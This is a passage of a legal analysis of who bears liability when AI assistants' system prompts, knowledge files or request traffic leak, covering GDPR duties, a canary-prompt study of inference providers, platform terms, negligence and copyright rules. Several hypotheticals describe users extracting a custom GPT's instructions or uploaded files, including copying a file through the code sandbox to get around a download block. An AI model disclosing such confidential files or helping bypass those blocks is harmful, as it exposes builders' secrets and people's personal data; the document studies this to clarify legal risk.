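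Once the agency learns what happened, it has to find out whether other customers received other rows. Only the platform has the conversation logs, and as a processor it must help the agency meet its notification duties. The agency should not wait for a complete answer, because Article 33 allows it to report within 72 hours and add details later. Passport numbers with names and dates can enable identity fraud, so the agency would probably have to tell the six customers too, and all 400 if it could not rule out a wider leak.

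A US travel agency that uploaded a customer spreadsheet would be subject to the FTC's unfairness test and state breach-notification laws, many of which cover only listed types of data. A clinic that uploaded the same spreadsheet would be subject to HIPAA.

### A privacy promise that does not match practice

A builder also depends on companies its customers never deal with. If the Lisbon agency ran its own website and rented a model through a service such as OpenRouter, every request would send the agency's system prompt and any retrieved passages to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its computers. Someone with access to that company's systems could read the prompt and passages without messaging the assistant.

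In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the chief research officer of the security company Dragos describes a test of whether anyone would use credentials found in AI prompts. From July to November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique links and fake credentials, known as canaries, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. No legitimate system had a reason to use the keys, so anyone who tried one had almost certainly read the prompt containing it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the researchers could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

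The method detects theft only if the thief uses the bait. If an intruder copies 1% of requests at random and tries 10% of the stolen keys, a thousand test requests would reveal the intruder 63% of the time, and three thousand would do so 95% of the time. An absence of alarms may therefore mean that the provider is secure or that an intruder has not yet used the bait. The method can also miss intruders who copy everything for a short period if the test requests arrive at other times.

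The researchers found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. The largest was in late October, when attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods and tested some of the keys in them within hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

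In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to mean that the provider does not routinely store a prompt after processing it. The setting may have worked as described, because an attacker can copy data as it arrives, even if the provider never stores it. In the October theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which Dragos takes as a sign that the attacker was copying traffic in this way. For a provider that loses data like this, the legal question is whether its security was appropriate, including its ability to detect an intruder.

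The conflict between promise and practice is clearer at a Chinese AI laboratory. Between July and October, its systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Dragos did not name the laboratory in its original post, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Dragos has identified it as MiniMax.

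MiniMax said on 24 November that a security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some. It said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the logged links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

This explanation doesn't account for what happened 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, when someone posted its secret link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so the person who posted the link had a stored copy of the rest. The incident shows that people could read part of a prompt more than three weeks after it was sent. It does not prove that MiniMax stored whole prompts, because the copy could have come from the company's security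 logs, which held links. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or on later attempts to download private code mentioned in the prompts.

Under US law, deception fits these facts better than unfairness because the FTC would not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss. The FTC's case against the dating service OkCupid and Match Group Americas is a close model. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes it as a classic deception case about false privacy promises, in which an AI company received users' data. The order bars future misrepresentations about data practices.

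The FTC would first have to establish who promised what. A customer who sets a retention flag is giving an instruction, and the promise to follow it may come from the laboratory, a US company that resells its model, or a router that lists the service as eligible. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention eligibility from 125 endpoints (connection points for particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It also told potentially affected customers. Good faith is not a complete defence to deception, but a router that corrected its list quickly would be a less likely target than a company that kept repeating a claim it knew to be false. The FTC can also act against a foreign company if its conduct causes foreseeable injury in the United States.

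European data protection law would apply only if the prompts contained personal data. Dragos's fake keys were not personal data, but an ordinary request to the Lisbon assistant might include a customer's name and travel dates. A processor must follow the controller's instructions. If it keeps data for its own purposes against those instructions, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. MiniMax could argue that checking links for security threats is a legitimate purpose, but it would have more trouble justifying the check on requests that customers had marked as not to be stored. China's Article 11 would not help the agency, because the agency is outside mainland China.

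A builder can use the same method by putting a fake key in its system prompt. An alarm would show that someone had read the prompt, which is useful to a builder that cannot see conversations. It would not show whether a user had extracted the prompt or an intruder had copied it at the provider, unless the builder's software put a different key in each request. If the stolen text could have included customers' data, the builder would have to investigate at once, because the 72-hour period starts when the builder is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

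## Who is liable when instructions or files leak

When a regulator fines an operator for poor security, the money goes to the state, so people who lost something in the leak need a separate claim. Whoever has to compensate them is liable. Liability often follows from fault, but a company that promised to cover another's losses must pay even if it did nothing wrong, and a careless company may owe nothing if nobody can prove a loss.

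Suppose the Lisbon agency builds a second assistant, a custom GPT for an engineering firm in Porto, and uploads one file. The file lists the discounts the agency has negotiated with hotels, the names and passport numbers of 40 of the firm's engineers, and the dates of secret visits to a company the firm hopes to buy. It also includes a chapter scanned from a commercial guidebook. A stranger who has the link gets the model to output the whole file.

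| Claimant | What it lost | Likely defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency (builder) | Secrecy of its discounts | OpenAI, as platform operator | OpenAI's terms |
| An engineer | Control of a passport number | The agency, perhaps OpenAI | Proving harm |
| The guidebook's publisher | Control of the chapter | The agency, perhaps OpenAI | Legal protection for hosts |
| The engineering firm (client) | Secrecy of its plans | The agency | Proving that the leak caused the loss |

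Any of them might also sue the stranger, if they could find out who it was.

### What the builder agreed to

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make a builder "solely responsible" for its GPT's content and settings and for any output based on them. This applies only between the builder and OpenAI, so an engineer who never accepted the terms can still sue either of them.

By sharing a GPT, the builder also grants two permanent licences. OpenAI may make any part of the GPT available to other users, and the terms list instructions as an example of GPT content. Users may copy, distribute and adapt any GPT content that appears in the output. A customer who gets the agency's instructions in a reply could argue that the agency had given permission to keep and share them, and so was not keeping them secret. The agency could answer that a licence to use output does not excuse how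 the customer obtained it, since OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to bypass protective measures. The agency can't license what it doesn't own, so the licences don't affect the publisher's rights in the chapter or the firm's rights in its secrets.

The *Terms of Use* cover individual accounts outside Europe. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms, and business plans have their own agreement, so the following figures apply to an American agency with an individual account. OpenAI does not promise that content will be secure, and it excludes liability for lost profits, goodwill and data. For anything left, the most a customer can recover is:

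maximum = the larger of *F* and $100

Here *F* is what the customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose. An agency paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if a rival used the leaked discounts to take half its business.

American courts have enforced clauses like these after a leak. In 2010 hackers broke into Silverpop, a company that ran email marketing for other businesses. One customer had stored almost half a million email addresses there and claimed the breach had destroyed the list's value. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit held that the lost value was a consequential loss, for which the contract excluded liability. The agency's discounts are much like that list, because their value also depends on other people not having them.

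A contract cannot exclude all liability. California law governs the *Terms of Use*, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company cannot limit damages for injuries it causes wilfully. Harm from a flaw that OpenAI had not noticed would not count as wilful. Harm from a flaw it had known about for a year would be a closer case, though knowing about a fault is different from intending harm. Portuguese law on standard terms, where it applies, also prevents a company from excluding liability for gross negligence, even towards another business.

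The terms require private arbitration for most disputes unless the customer opts out within 30 days. This may be one reason builders' claims against platforms do not appear in published judgments.

### How far a warning shifts the risk

OpenAI's upload warning of November 2023 covered downloads and also said that conversations "may include file contents", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs could be leaking your sensitive data* (2023). A builder who read this and uploaded a secret anyway would have trouble blaming OpenAI if the secret appeared in a chat.

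But a warning shifts only the risks it describes, and this one did not mention the hidden messages that exposed file text. Nor did it cover a leak that one builder reported on OpenAI's forum in *Concerns About File Information Extraction from GPTs Uploads*, where an outside website, GPTsHunter, was listing the names and approximate sizes of the files in his GPT. After OpenAI blocked ordinary download links for users, a builder who noticed could also reasonably have concluded that the warning about downloads was out of date.

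OpenAI's later guidance is less cautious. Its guide to creating GPTs suggests "internal content" for knowledge files without saying that users may be able to extract it. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* distinguishes permission to chat with a GPT from permission to view its settings, and public GPTs cannot offer permission to view settings. A builder might take that as an assurance that the public can't see the instructions. OpenAI could reply that the permission controls access to a settings page, not what the model writes. The builder's argument would be stronger on Poe, because Poe offers confidentiality as a setting.

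In another forum post, *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a builder reported that proprietary files could be opened from within a GPT and asked whether this was a bug. OpenAI now gives people who submit plugins, which are replacing GPTs, a plainer instruction to keep private credentials and secrets out of the package they upload.

A warning also protects a company only against people who have seen it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. The engineers in Porto never saw the upload page, so OpenAI could not use the warning on it against them in the same way.

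### The client's claim

The engineering firm has a contract with the agency and probably none with OpenAI for this assistant, so it would sue the agency. If the agency promised to keep the firm's information confidential, the leak is probably a breach however careful the agency was. If it promised only to take reasonable care, the firm must show that uploading the visit dates was careless. That would not be difficult, since an assistant that books trains doesn't need to know why someone is travelling. Some confidentiality clauses also forbid passing information to any other company without consent, and under such a clause the agency broke its promise when it uploaded the file.

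The firm must then show that the leak caused a loss. If the company it wanted to buy raised its price by €50,000 the following week, the firm would need evidence that the seller had seen the dates and had not simply received a better offer.

If the firm succeeds, the agency may be unable to pass on the cost. An American agency would owe its client the full €50,000 and could recover at most $240 from OpenAI under the terms for individuals. A builder who works for clients therefore needs insurance or a cap on liability in its client contracts. Insurance may have become harder to get. According to Bush and Gray, insurers are starting to ask about AI when policies come up for renewal and may exclude AI incidents if the customer has no documented risk assessment.

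Such files sometimes contain clients' secrets. In *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025) found 618 cases of leakage among 1,331 GPTs with uploaded files. The exposed material included a bank's internal audit records of transactions.

### The people named in the file

In the United States, an engineer would probably sue for negligence. The engineer would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

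Courts disagree about the duty. Many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that an employer had to take reasonable care of data it had required 62,000 employees to provide. The agency, which collected the passport numbers, is in a similar position. OpenAI never dealt with the engineers, but that may not be a complete defence. In 2021 a federal judge in South Carolina let negligence claims go ahead against Blackbaud, which hosted donor records for charities and schools, although the people suing had dealt only with those organisations. The ruling came before trial, so it did not establish that Blackbaud had been negligent.

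Breach is the easiest element to prove against the agency, because it could have deleted the column of passport numbers in a minute. Causation is harder to prove because the stranger's message came between the upload and the harm, though this doesn't help the agency if it should have expected such messages. An engineer whose passport number had already leaked from an airline would also have to show which leak the identity thief used.

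Most American claims of this kind would probably fail because the plaintiffs could not show harm. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people can claim damages in federal court only for a concrete injury. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue, but the rest could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the error.

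*McMorris v. Carlos Lopez* (2021) resembles the Porto leak more closely. An employee accidentally emailed the social security numbers of about 130 current and former colleagues to around 65 people at the company. The Second Circuit dismissed the claim because nobody had tried to steal the data and there was no sign anyone had misused it. An engineer could point out that the stranger in the Porto leak did try to get the file. In 2023 the same court allowed a claim by a woman whose name and social security number had been exposed to hackers, although nobody had yet used them.

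The engineers would have a stronger claim under European law. Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice requires actual damage but sets no minimum level of seriousness, and it accepts that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. But in a 2024 case, staff at the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person, and an employee got them back within about half an hour. The court said that if nobody had read the papers, a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not damage.

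A German case from 2024 is closer to extraction than any of these. Strangers had entered lists of phone numbers into Facebook's public contact search and matched them with the profiles of about 533 million users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself and suggested about €100 per person in compensation. At that rate, the 40 engineers would receive €4,000 in total. One engineer would be unlikely to sue for €100, but compensation for a file naming 40,000 people would total €4 million.

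These claims would mainly be against the agency, as controller. If OpenAI was acting as the agency's processor, it would be liable only if it had broken the GDPR's specific rules for processors, which include appropriate security, or had gone against the agency's instructions.

### Chatbots in court

No court appears to have decided what a platform operator owes when a user extracts a prompt or a file through a model. Bush and Gray list the duty of care in deploying AI among the new questions that prompt injection raises. Existing decisions about chatbots concern other kinds of harm.

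In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer C$650.88. The Lisbon agency would therefore gain little by arguing that the model, not the agency, had disclosed the file.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design and let those claims proceed. The parties later settled. The decision suggests a court may examine how an operator built its system as well as what the system wrote. This would matter if a leak came from a flaw in the platform.

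Only one of these disputes involved a defendant's model giving out protected text, and it concerned training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, after ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI had chosen that training data, but it could argue that the builder chose the text in a knowledge file, so the court's reasoning would apply only in part to knowledge files.

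### The publisher of the guidebook

The agency probably infringed copyright when it scanned and uploaded the chapter, whether or not the file later leaked. The publisher may still prefer to sue OpenAI, which has more money and can remove the file.

Shen and colleagues write that OpenAI, as a platform, is "legally obligated to remove infringing files on time" under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This is a common reading of the Act, but it mistakes a condition for a duty. Section 512(c) of the US copyright statute shields a host from damages for material that it stores at a user's direction. To keep that protection, the host must:

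- have no knowledge of the infringement, or remove the material quickly once it has
- respond quickly to a valid notice from the copyright owner
- receive no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control
- register an agent to receive notices
- have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and apply it.

A host that ignores a notice loses the safe harbour, but ignoring the notice does not itself break the law. The publisher must still prove that the host is liable under ordinary copyright rules, and the statute expressly preserves the host's other defences. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, which means it either encouraged infringement or designed the service for it. Knowing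 about the infringement is not enough. OpenAI could therefore ignore the publisher's notice, lose the safe harbour and still defeat a claim of contributory infringement, although the publisher could also argue that OpenAI had made infringing copies itself.

A company with millions of users has good reason to meet the conditions, since US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. OpenAI's terms name a copyright agent, list what a notice must contain and provide for closing repeat infringers' accounts "where appropriate".

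The safe harbour also doesn't oblige a host to search its servers. Under *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), general awareness that users upload infringing material does not count as knowledge, because the host must know about particular items. If a study found that more than a quarter of a sample of PDFs looked infringing, OpenAI could not identify which files to remove from that finding alone.

A takedown notice has to identify the material, which is difficult for publishers because knowledge files are not public. According to WIRED, the Danish textbook publisher Praxis searched the GPT Store in 2024, found GPTs that seemed to draw on its books and sent takedown requests. A GPT's public description may provide a clue, but the publisher might have to extract the files to confirm that they include a whole book.

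It is also unclear how far section 512(c) covers a model's answers. Courts have applied it to automatic steps that make stored files accessible, such as converting a video to another format. Sending the scanned chapter to a user's browser resembles those steps. A model that rewrites the chapter as a walking tour does much more than make it accessible, and a court could decide that the resulting infringement does not occur "by reason of the storage".

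Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects a host from liability for illegal content that users store, provided the host does not know about it or removes it quickly after finding out. Article 16 also requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content and to handle reports promptly and carefully, whether or not they seek that protection. The EU rules cover all kinds of illegal content, whereas section 512 covers only copyright, so the engineering firm could use them to report a file containing its trade secrets.

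European hosts cannot use this protection against claims under the GDPR. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), someone posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and gave her phone number. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the data in the advertisement and could not rely on the hosting rules, then in an earlier directive, to avoid its obligations under the GDPR. An engineer might make the same argument against a platform that organises and promotes other people's GPTs. However, the marketplace displayed its advertisements to everyone, while OpenAI did not mean to display the files.

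### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The EU's revised directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it can cover a hosted assistant.

The directive will seldom help the victims of a leak. Only individuals can claim, which rules out the agency, the firm and the publisher. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. Its introductory text distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, so leaking an engineer's passport number does not count as destroying it. Under that text, a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability.

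The result could change if the leak led to another kind of harm. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health, so an engineer might have a claim if the file revealed which hotel she was staying in, a stalker used it to find her, and she developed such an illness as a result. If the file contained a password, and an intruder used it to delete a customer's private photographs, the directive might cover their loss. Both claimants would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

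### A careless upload and a broken access check

Suppose the stranger simply asked the assistant who was travelling in May, and the model answered with names and passport numbers from the file. The agency chose the file and could have removed the passport numbers, so it would probably be liable to the engineers and the firm and have no realistic claim against OpenAI.

Now suppose the agency had uploaded a file containing only its own discounts, with no personal data or client secrets, for signed-in staff with individual permission. A fault in the platform then let anyone on the internet download it. The agency was not careless, and OpenAI failed to enforce its own access rule. The agency might still recover very little from OpenAI, because the terms limit its claim regardless of who was at fault.

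The hardest case combines the two. The agency uploads the passport numbers, and the stranger gets around OpenAI's block on downloads by copying the file in the code sandbox. The agency shouldn't have uploaded the numbers, but it could reasonably have expected the block to work. If both companies broke the GDPR, an engineer can claim the whole amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. If a court held the agency 60% responsible for the €4,000 and the agency paid the engineers in full, it could then claim €1,600 from OpenAI. OpenAI would probably answer that its terms limit this claim too.

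Under the US terms for individuals, a business customer must reimburse OpenAI for claims that third parties bring over the customer's content, so if the engineers sued OpenAI, it might seek reimbursement from the agency. California courts are reluctant to read a general clause like this as covering losses from a company's own active negligence, which gives the agency a good defence if the broken block caused the leak.

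All of this assumes someone can show which route the file took. A copy of the file looks the same whether it came from the chat, the sandbox or a hidden message, so a builder who suspects a leak should ask OpenAI in writing to preserve its conversation logs before it deletes them.
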